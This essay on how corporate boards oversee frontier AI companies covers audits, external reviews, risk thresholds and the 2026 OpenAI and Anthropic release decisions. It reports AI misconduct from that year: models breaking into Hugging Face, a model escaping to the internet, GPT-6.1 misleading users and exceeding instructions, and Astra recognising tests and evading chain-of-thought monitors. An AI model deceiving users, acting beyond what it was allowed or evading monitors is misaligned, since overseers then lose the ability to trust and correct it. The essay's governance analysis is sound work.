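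The idea is part of the three lines of defence, a framework that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build a model, and they must manage the risks it creates. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who help and challenge the builders but still work for management. The third line is internal audit, which works for the board.

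If a model might have crossed a threshold in biology, the research team would run the tests and write up the results. The risk team would question whether the testers had tried hard enough. The auditors would then check whether anyone had answered the risk team's questions. Schuett suggests the auditors could also sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations, hire outside hackers to test security, and hear from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

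There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk. Most listed companies have adopted them, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether they work. Research on internal audit alone is somewhat more encouraging. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, though this doesn't show that risk actually fell more. Critics point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and that when several groups are responsible, each can assume that another has dealt with a problem.

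Auditors can also come under management's influence, and few people know both auditing and AI. Auditors also slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that would have added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be in society's interest and possibly the company's.

Auditors have to examine more than the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, such as monitoring and security, and of how people make decisions about it. A company can do well on decision-making and still be unsafe. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it had not fixed the known software flaws that attackers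 used.

They favour a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists where necessary. This limits the most sensitive material to a few people while giving the board expertise that its own auditors may lack. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to report the results of such checks to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the checking.

Even a quick review by auditors takes about six to eight weeks, and by a count that Gomez and colleagues cite, companies released major models about every 110 days. A board that calls in the auditors only when a paper arrives will either delay the decision considerably or get the answer too late. It makes more sense for the auditors to examine the testing process in advance, so that they later need to check only the new results and any departures from the usual process.

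A risk committee of the board can do some of the detailed reading. It should get the paper early enough to send it back, and should talk to dissenting staff without their managers in the room. But the other directors may defer to the committee. At Anthropic, where the safety and risk committee has two members, that would leave very few people to notice a mistake.

### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company's executives for promotion, although they may depend on them for access and future work. Anthropic's policy requires its reviewers to have significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in the company. The people who carry out a review also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic.

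The trust can also ask for a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report. It had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, even though Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. Mowshowitz wrote that he would at minimum ask for one next time.

The reviewers can see far more than the public. They get the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. For its work on the February report, METR (2026) received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so an outsider with only the published version could not have checked it as thoroughly.

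A review based on a company's answers is still weaker than one based on its evidence. Gomez and colleagues observe that METR based its 2025 review mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive material behind those responses. A director told that an outside organisation has "reviewed" a paper should ask which results the organisation reproduced or inspected and which it accepted without checking.

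Anthropic's usual timetable also makes external review less useful to directors. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days, by which time management has normally decided. METR published its review of the section on automated research in May 2026, more than two months after the report. Its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 came a month after the report's first version, and by then METR (2026) had also received a revised one.

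A company can get this criticism earlier. Anthropic (2025) sent a draft of its pilot risk report to METR and the Stress-Testing Team and edited it in response before publishing it. Anthropic's current policy is to try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust review a report, and it may require this later. A board could also decline to vote until it has the external review.

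### Approve, delay or refuse

Once directors have the evidence, they can approve the proposal, approve it with conditions, delay it until a fixed date or refuse it.

The conditions a board attaches to an approval are useful only if someone can check them. "Strengthen monitoring" is too vague to check, but "monitor all internal use by 1 March, and have internal audit confirm it" is specific enough. The approval should lapse if the company misses the date. It is better to require the work before a release, because after launch directors can enforce a condition only by taking the product away from customers.

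If the board delays its decision, it should set a deadline and a question to answer by then. In the earlier example, the board might allow four weeks for a second, different test, which could lower the estimated chance that the model is over the threshold from 5.3% to 1.2% or reveal a problem. If the directors can't agree by the deadline, the model should stay on hold, because otherwise the executives who want to release it could get their way just by waiting.

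Directors who refuse approval should specify what they are refusing, including whether the company may still use the model internally. Anthropic decided not to release the model that its August report calls Model 2, but kept it for internal use. If a board rejected a release because a model might undermine the company's research, allowing internal use would leave much of the danger in place. The directors should also explain what new evidence would change their minds, so that management doesn't return a month later with a better presentation of the same case.

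### What a delay is worth

Directors also have to weigh the cost of a delay, which management can usually estimate fairly well, against a small reduction in the chance of a disaster. In a hypothetical example, a company could release a model now, with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a disaster, or delay it for several months to improve its safeguards, which would cost $400 million and cut the chance to 1 in 1,500.

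The delay therefore reduces the chance of disaster by 1 in 750. It is worth its $400 million cost only if the disaster would cause more than $300 billion in harm (750 times $400 million).

Suppose the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm in total, but the company would lose only $100 billion, because that would bankrupt it. If its directors count only the company's losses, the delay saves an average of $133 million and costs $400 million, so they release the model. If they count everyone's losses, the delay saves an average of $1.33 billion, so they wait, even though their assessment of the model and its safeguards is the same. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, so they ought to count the full $1 trillion.

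The calculation can look more precise than the evidence allows. If the extra safeguards would reduce the chance only to 1 in 600, the harm would have to exceed $1.2 trillion to justify the delay, and the public-spirited board would release too. Few safety teams could tell 1 in 600 from 1 in 1,500 with any confidence. The calculation is still useful, because directors can see which assumption their decision depends on and ask staff to spend the next month on that one.

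### When rivals release anyway

Suppose that two rivals have similar models, and that most attackers who couldn't use this company's model would use one of theirs. The delay is then only a tenth as effective, reducing the chance of disaster by 1 in 7,500. That saves an average of $133 million, even counting the full trillion, so the public-spirited board also releases the model.

If the other two boards reason in the same way, all three companies release, and the chance of disaster stays at 1 in 500. If all three had waited, attackers could not have used another company's new model instead. The chance would have fallen by the full 1 in 750, a reduction worth $1.33 billion, against a combined cost of $1.2 billion. The real cost would probably have been lower, because much of what a company loses by waiting alone is business that goes to its rivals. But with many more companies, the combined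 cost could exceed the benefit, so this example doesn't show that everyone should always wait.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warned in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but the industry as a whole could avoid them, as could a government that can regulate all of it.

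The choice of baseline makes the argument easier to abuse. Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a company should compare a new model with a world that already includes its own earlier models. If it does, each release makes the next one look less dangerous. They also advise companies to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

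Anthropic responds that falling behind also creates safety risks. If careful developers stop while others continue, it argues, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. In the example, a delay lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 7,500. Suppose it would also let a careless rival take the lead, and that this would raise the chance by 1 in 5,000. The delay would then make disaster more likely overall, so the board should release the model even if waiting costs nothing.

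The logic is sound, but nobody can measure the 1 in 5,000, and every developer can regard itself as the careful one. The course it supports is also the most profitable one for the company. A board that hears this argument should ask which safety research needed a frontier model, whether anyone else adopted the results, and whether last year's predictions about rivals came true. Anthropic's August report has a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company, so its directors at least have specific claims to test.

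The argument also tends to assume that rivals will ignore a delay. Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have prompted others to act. They doubt that a report which calls the risk unacceptable and justifies deployment anyway would have the same effect. In the example, a one in four chance that both rivals would follow is enough to change the answer, because the delay then saves an average of about $433 million, slightly more than it costs the company.

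Williams and Freund also conclude that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The company should find that hard to dispute. Directors who approve a release on marginal grounds could make this push for regulation a condition of approval, with a named executive responsible for it and a date.

### Setting a limit in advance

A board could avoid arguing about acceptable risk for each model by setting a limit beforehand. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold. It caps how likely a harm of a given severity may be, for example at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to 1,000 deaths.

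Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries also require companies to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

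A limit on risk can lead to a different decision than a cost-benefit analysis. In the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities have treated a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable. If the invented disaster would kill that many people and its odds are per year, the model's risk would be more than six times that limit even after the delay. A board that applied the limit would refuse to release the model until the safeguards improved much further, while the board that counted everyone's losses would release it after several months.

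A limit, like a framework approved early, is attractive because directors choose it before they know what they will lose by keeping to it. A common measure also lets a company compare dangers. Otherwise, it might spend heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger one from cyberattacks.

But Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are still highly unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the numbers come mostly from modelling and expert judgement. If a release depends on one number, staff also have a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking several people, including outsiders, and giving each only part of the question. One might estimate the chance that an attacker could acquire a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it successfully, so that no single person can easily sway the overall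 estimate.

Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from a 1 in a million to a 1 in 100 billion chance per year. AI may also bring benefits that have no close equivalent in aviation or nuclear power, and people disagree about how much risk those benefits could justify.

The scope of a limit matters as much as the number. If a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk from each model and releases ten in a year, it has accepted a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced them with a single limit for all three. The period matters too, since a limit that covers only the next 12 months could exclude a biological weapon that might take several years to develop.

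For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when a model is ready. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, management could still be required to notify the board, which might then have a veto or have to give its permission. An estimate too rough to decide what happens to a model may still be good enough to decide who should review it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators would ultimately have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit.

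A developer can also change its limits. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. A board could address this concern by refusing to relax a limit while any model is awaiting a decision under it.

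## What boards and their committees did in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that a board might reserve for itself. They stopped and restarted training runs, held back models that were nearly ready, and released a model that had crossed the highest threshold in its developer's framework. Managers announced or explained these decisions. The directors' role in them is mostly unknown, though the companies' own rules show what powers the directors had.

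| 2026 | What the company did | What directors or trustees could do |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos | Vote, if the case for release relied enough on comparison with rivals |
| July to August | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks | The board could reverse the decision; the SSC's power over training is unclear |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its largest training run | The board could reverse the decision; the SSC's power over training is unclear |
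| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | The SSC could require a halt |
| Late September | OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | The board could reverse the decision |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run | The board could overrule management, but the policy required no vote |

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that a board committee has delayed a model is the testimony that Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, gave on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain, Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its "final review", and that waiting for an answer had delayed the model. He added that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

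The mention of a final review is the most reassuring part, because OpenAI's framework doesn't require management to wait for the SSC. If the committee does review models before release in practice, it has more influence than the written rules suggest. A committee that reviews last can also delay a release without voting, by asking a question that takes staff weeks to answer.

But Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The two requests may have had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots so badly designed that they harm people's mental health.

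The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Management never refused a request, so it remains unknown whether the committee could have enforced one. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the court that its oversight worked. Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI on most other points, still found the testimony encouraging.

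All of this happened before Astra, so the testimony can't show how the committee handled a model at the Critical level.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had to decide before OpenAI did how widely to release a model with dangerous cyber abilities. It restricted access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a product executive at the company, said at the time that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon nonetheless affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September.

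Anthropic's policy gave the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a vote only if the case for going ahead relied enough on a comparison with rivals. By June the trustees were entitled to regular briefings, so they probably knew much about Mythos. It is unclear whether they pressed for the restrictions or wanted stricter ones. Any advice they gave did not bind the company.

A board's consent adds little when management voluntarily restricts a model, but it could add much more when management wants to loosen the restrictions, because the company then has a product to sell and customers waiting for it. Management reached that point with Mythos in June. A rule that required board sign-off only for a model's first release would not have applied to that decision.

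### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI had slowed down before it became worried about Astra. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, including some of the training for Astra, which had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI later deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that was involved in the break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

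On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it paused only the internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls. Other work continued while automated monitors checked the model's reasoning and alerted staff to risky actions. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of research workloads on hold and was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

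OpenAI also voluntarily told the US government about its plan to delay the release, a White House official confirmed to Axios. The administration then reviewed Astra under a voluntary arrangement that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The White House has not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell what would have happened if the officials had objected.

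The government's part in the decision is therefore better documented than the SSC's. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, or in the safety overview it published on the day of the release. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, were among the managers and researchers who explained the decision to reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

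The committee may well have held a final review of the kind Kolter described, and OpenAI may have seen no reason to publicise it. Or it may have received a briefing and raised no objection, which is enough for a release to go ahead under OpenAI's rules. An outsider could not tell which happened. The committee had two days before the release if it waited for OpenAI to confirm that Astra was Critical, or 27 if it followed the testing from 7 August. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, had not yet joined the committee.

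The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong. The model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it took over a well-protected browser and then ran commands on the computer itself. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

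OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In the same post, it disclosed that it had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

That restart may have needed a board's attention more than the release did. OpenAI had held back the run along with others meant for future versions of Astra, so the company was resuming work on more capable successors while still deciding how dangerous Astra was. The public learned of the restart four days later. The SSC's explicit power to halt covers releases, not restarted training runs. The full board could have reversed the decision, but only if someone had told the directors about it.

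OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend later to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

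### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

A director asked to approve this release would have had to judge both the danger that people might misuse Astra to attack computer systems and the danger that Astra might attack such systems without being asked.

OpenAI's main published figure on misuse comes from tests in which attackers try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%.

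Whether 8.5% is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the 91.5% figure measures only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for dangerous exchanges, watches high-risk accounts more closely and withholds the strongest functions from most users. A board would need to know how often an attacker gets past all of these safeguards together.

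The comparison with Sol probably makes Astra look better than it should, too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes a similar set of tests and notes that earlier models should be expected to score lower, because the prompts came from systems instructed to break them. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training. It also found that Astra held up better than earlier models as an attacker made more attempts.

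The evidence on unauthorised behaviour looked even better at first, but OpenAI qualified it six days after the release. OpenAI had taken the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get at those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In the revised system card, OpenAI explained how this test related to Astra's training and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. It also pointed to signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. A committee that relied on the original card would have seen the result without those warnings.

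Monitoring was supposed to catch whatever the training had missed. OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. This works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less "monitorable" than Sol, because Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. The monitors didn't notice when testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, and they sometimes missed certain kinds of sabotage that testers told it to carry out.

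OpenAI had reasons to go ahead anyway. The failures came mostly from tests in which people had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

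The two protections fail together. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the people who deploy it need a monitor that works, but a count of flags is less informative when the model has become better at avoiding them. The appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework gives an example of how to test a monitor for the lower, High level. People build or imitate a deliberately hostile AI agent, and the monitor should catch a high proportion of its harmful actions. Astra's results suggest that the monitors had at least partly failed a test of that kind.

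This did not breach OpenAI's framework, which gives the test only as an example and lets the company rely on other evidence, such as signs that the model has good values. The case for release therefore depended heavily on Astra's good behaviour in tests. A committee could reasonably have accepted that case. It could also have asked for another month of work on the monitors, or for a narrower release until they improved, but the public cannot tell whether it asked for either.

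### A threshold without safeguards

OpenAI had defined what would make a model Critical but had not specified which safeguards such a model would need. Its framework required only that the company halt further development until it had done so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier critique of the 2025 version, had warned that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

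OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain, which put the framework's age at 17 months, argued that the company was therefore improvising protections "at the moment of need" when it should have drawn them from an existing standard. The framework requires OpenAI to review it at least once a year, but the review doesn't have to result in changes.

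OpenAI can still argue that it kept to the wording of the clause, which requires it to specify adequate safeguards but does not say that they must appear in the framework itself. By 1 September OpenAI had described isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights, restricted network access and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. These are substantial measures, and some may be better than anything OpenAI could have written in April 2025, before it had seen a model like Astra.

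The timing of the designation also helped keep the framework's strictest clause, the instruction to halt, from clearly coming into force. For more than three weeks after 7 August, Astra was a model that might be Critical, and OpenAI slowed its development without stopping it. If the company had declared Astra Critical on the first day, the instruction would have applied before the new controls were ready. By the time OpenAI confirmed the finding, it already had safeguards in place. Nothing suggests that staff delayed the finding for this reason, since they were still running tests that a careful company would want.

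The more serious objection is that management decided which safeguards a Critical model needed while it had such a model waiting for release, and then decided that the model had met that standard. Because there was no standard from 2025, a committee had nothing that predated Astra to compare its safeguards with, and could only ask whether management's new standard seemed sensible.

OpenAI responded to its critics by saying it would revise the framework. On 18 August it promised to bring the new safeguards together in the framework and to involve outside organisations. In November, it described some of the changes it had made, including "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. It also now trains frontier models without live internet access. These commitments are more specific than the old instruction to halt. But OpenAI can change a practice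 described only in a post more easily than a rule in the framework, because changes to the framework must at least go through the Safety Advisory Group.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, as early as October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and CNBC confirmed this on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

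The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complicated jobs on its own, and it gave up less easily. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on with tasks without checking with them, and occasionally used outside tools when doing so was risky. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* added that it appeared more deceptive than GPT-6. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

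The public record does not show who made this decision. Jain explained it, but press accounts attribute it to the company and don't mention the SSC. The simplest explanation is that staff found the problems and management agreed, leaving the committee nothing to halt. Another possibility is that the committee asked for more data, as it had with earlier models, and the answers settled the matter.

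If management did act alone, the case is evidence that executives will sometimes withhold a product without directors making them do so. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks and accepted bad publicity on the eve of its own conference. The loss was limited, though, because the company hoped to reuse the underlying model in later versions of GPT-6. It had also released two other GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon.

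The case also shows that a board vote tied to capability thresholds can miss other kinds of faults. GPT-6.1's faults were dishonesty and a tendency to exceed its instructions, and OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for either. A rule that required a vote only when a model first reached Critical would have applied to GPT-6 Astra but not to GPT-6.1, its less honest successor. To cover such a model, the rule would have to require a vote on every successor to a Critical model, or at least on any that did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and obedience.

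It is also unclear what happened to GPT-6.1 inside OpenAI. Jain said that the company wants its models to be safe wherever people use them, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", which suggests a lower bar for employees. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely for coding. If GPT-6.1 passed the same tests, it could be helping to build its successors even though OpenAI considered it too misleading for customers. Any committee that approved withholding it from customers should have asked how it was being used internally.

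On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

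No board can meet in 35 seconds, but directors can decide in advance who may order a halt to training and, more importantly, who may lift that order. After 11 days, somebody at OpenAI judged that training could safely resume, and somebody had made a similar judgement on 28 August. Both times, a committee could have reviewed the evidence first.

On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day without supervision has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that waits for questions. Such a change can require a new assessment under OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI published at least some new safety information in the appendix. If the SSC had approved Astra on 3 September, its approval would have been for a rather different product from the one customers were using by the end of the month.

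### Anthropic delays a training run

In September, Anthropic's executives called for AI developers to slow down, and Altman endorsed the proposal. Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

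Amodei announced two other measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

The delay is in tension with Anthropic's argument, in its February policy, that a developer who pauses alone could leave the world less safe. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, estimated that the six-week delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most about 7% of that time. Such a large difference isn't surprising, because rivals keep working during the delay, and so do Anthropic's own researchers on a smaller scale.

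The estimate suggests that one company can't slow the field much by stopping alone. But Amodei mainly wanted time to improve security and alignment, which the estimate measures poorly. If six weeks of that work makes the next model noticeably harder to steal or less likely to deceive people, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive just as soon as they would have without it. Directors would need a list of what Anthropic meant to finish by January, and someone to check then whether it had.

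Anthropic's policy did not require the board or the LTBT to vote on the delay, because the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit. The policy also has no special procedure for ending such a pause. If Amodei decided in January that the security work was good enough, or that a rival had advanced too far for Anthropic to keep waiting, he could start the run without the directors' approval unless the company's case relied heavily on marginal risk. The directors could forbid the run by an ordinary vote, as they can any management decision, if they knew of it in time.

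The 14-day wait may be the most useful of the three measures for a board, although Anthropic did not present it as a board measure. It comes after a model exists and before the model starts helping to build its successor. Two weeks is long enough for the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee to read the test results, question the staff who disagreed and call a meeting of the full board. But management would have to send them the results on the first day, and the present policy lets it wait until it has made its decision.

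## How board oversight fails and how the failure shows

Directors can use a waiting period, or any other power, only if someone tells them there is a decision to make. In 2022 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company, but Helen Toner, a member at the time, says the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### A launch that nobody mentioned to the board

In May 2024, six months after leaving OpenAI's board, Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast that the company had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the directors in advance. She also said that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

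Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection of events. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". It was a chat window for a type of model that software developers could already use, and many staff expected little public interest. Management may have thought the launch too small to mention.

A board can therefore miss an important decision without anyone hiding it. A rule requiring notice whenever a model crossed a capability threshold would not have helped with ChatGPT, because its abilities were mostly not new. Its release brought them to far more people, about 100 million within two months by one widely quoted estimate. A notice rule would have to cover new ways of reaching the public as well as new abilities.

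To test whether management keeps the board informed, a director can ask the company secretary to list everything the company released or began using internally in the past year, and to note when the board heard of each item and from whom. If the board learned of several items from the press or an employee, it has an oversight problem, even if none of those items did any harm.

The usual remedy is to require management to send the directors a calendar of upcoming launches. But management also decides what goes on the calendar, and a company that releases something every week can list an important launch among fifty trivial ones, where directors may miss it. It helps if someone outside the product teams, such as the head of internal audit, can add items.

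### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to approve either company's deployments of OpenAI's most powerful models. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, who relied on it to do the detailed checking.

*The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes two lapses. In the winter of 2022, the directors were considering three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Altman told them the joint panel had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested a version of the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The directors learned of the test when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor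 Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned it during the meeting.

Microsoft first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, but corrected itself after the paper published the story in June 2024. Its search engine, Bing, had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The panel had not reviewed these tests beforehand but approved them later.

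The three enhancements may have an innocent explanation, since a busy executive can easily believe that colleagues have finished a review when they haven't. Either way, the directors would have been misinformed, because they had delegated a check and then accepted a manager's word that it had taken place.

Toner exposed the problem by asking for the paperwork, which any director can do. If one in ten of a company's approvals is missing, a director who asks for five at random each quarter has a 41% chance of finding a gap in the first quarter and an 88% chance within a year. This check takes little effort, but it works only on decisions that somebody has recorded. For example, the Indian test would not have appeared on a list of OpenAI's own launches, because Microsoft ran it.

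A company could set up its systems so that they won't serve a model to users until the board's approval is on file. That works less well when a partner runs the model on its own computers. The partner's contract would need to include the same condition, and the developer would need to be able to inspect the partner's records.

In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, former directors repeated under oath that Altman had misled them, and the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, Gioino reports. Musk had sued over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the board's dealings is right.

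### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors no longer trusted what Altman told them. On 17 November those four directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed him as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example.

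Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day. Investors, who had money at stake, pressed the directors to take Altman back. Employees had money at stake too, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

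Talks over the weekend failed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had become interim chief executive on Friday but wanted Altman back, and on Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed it.

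Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

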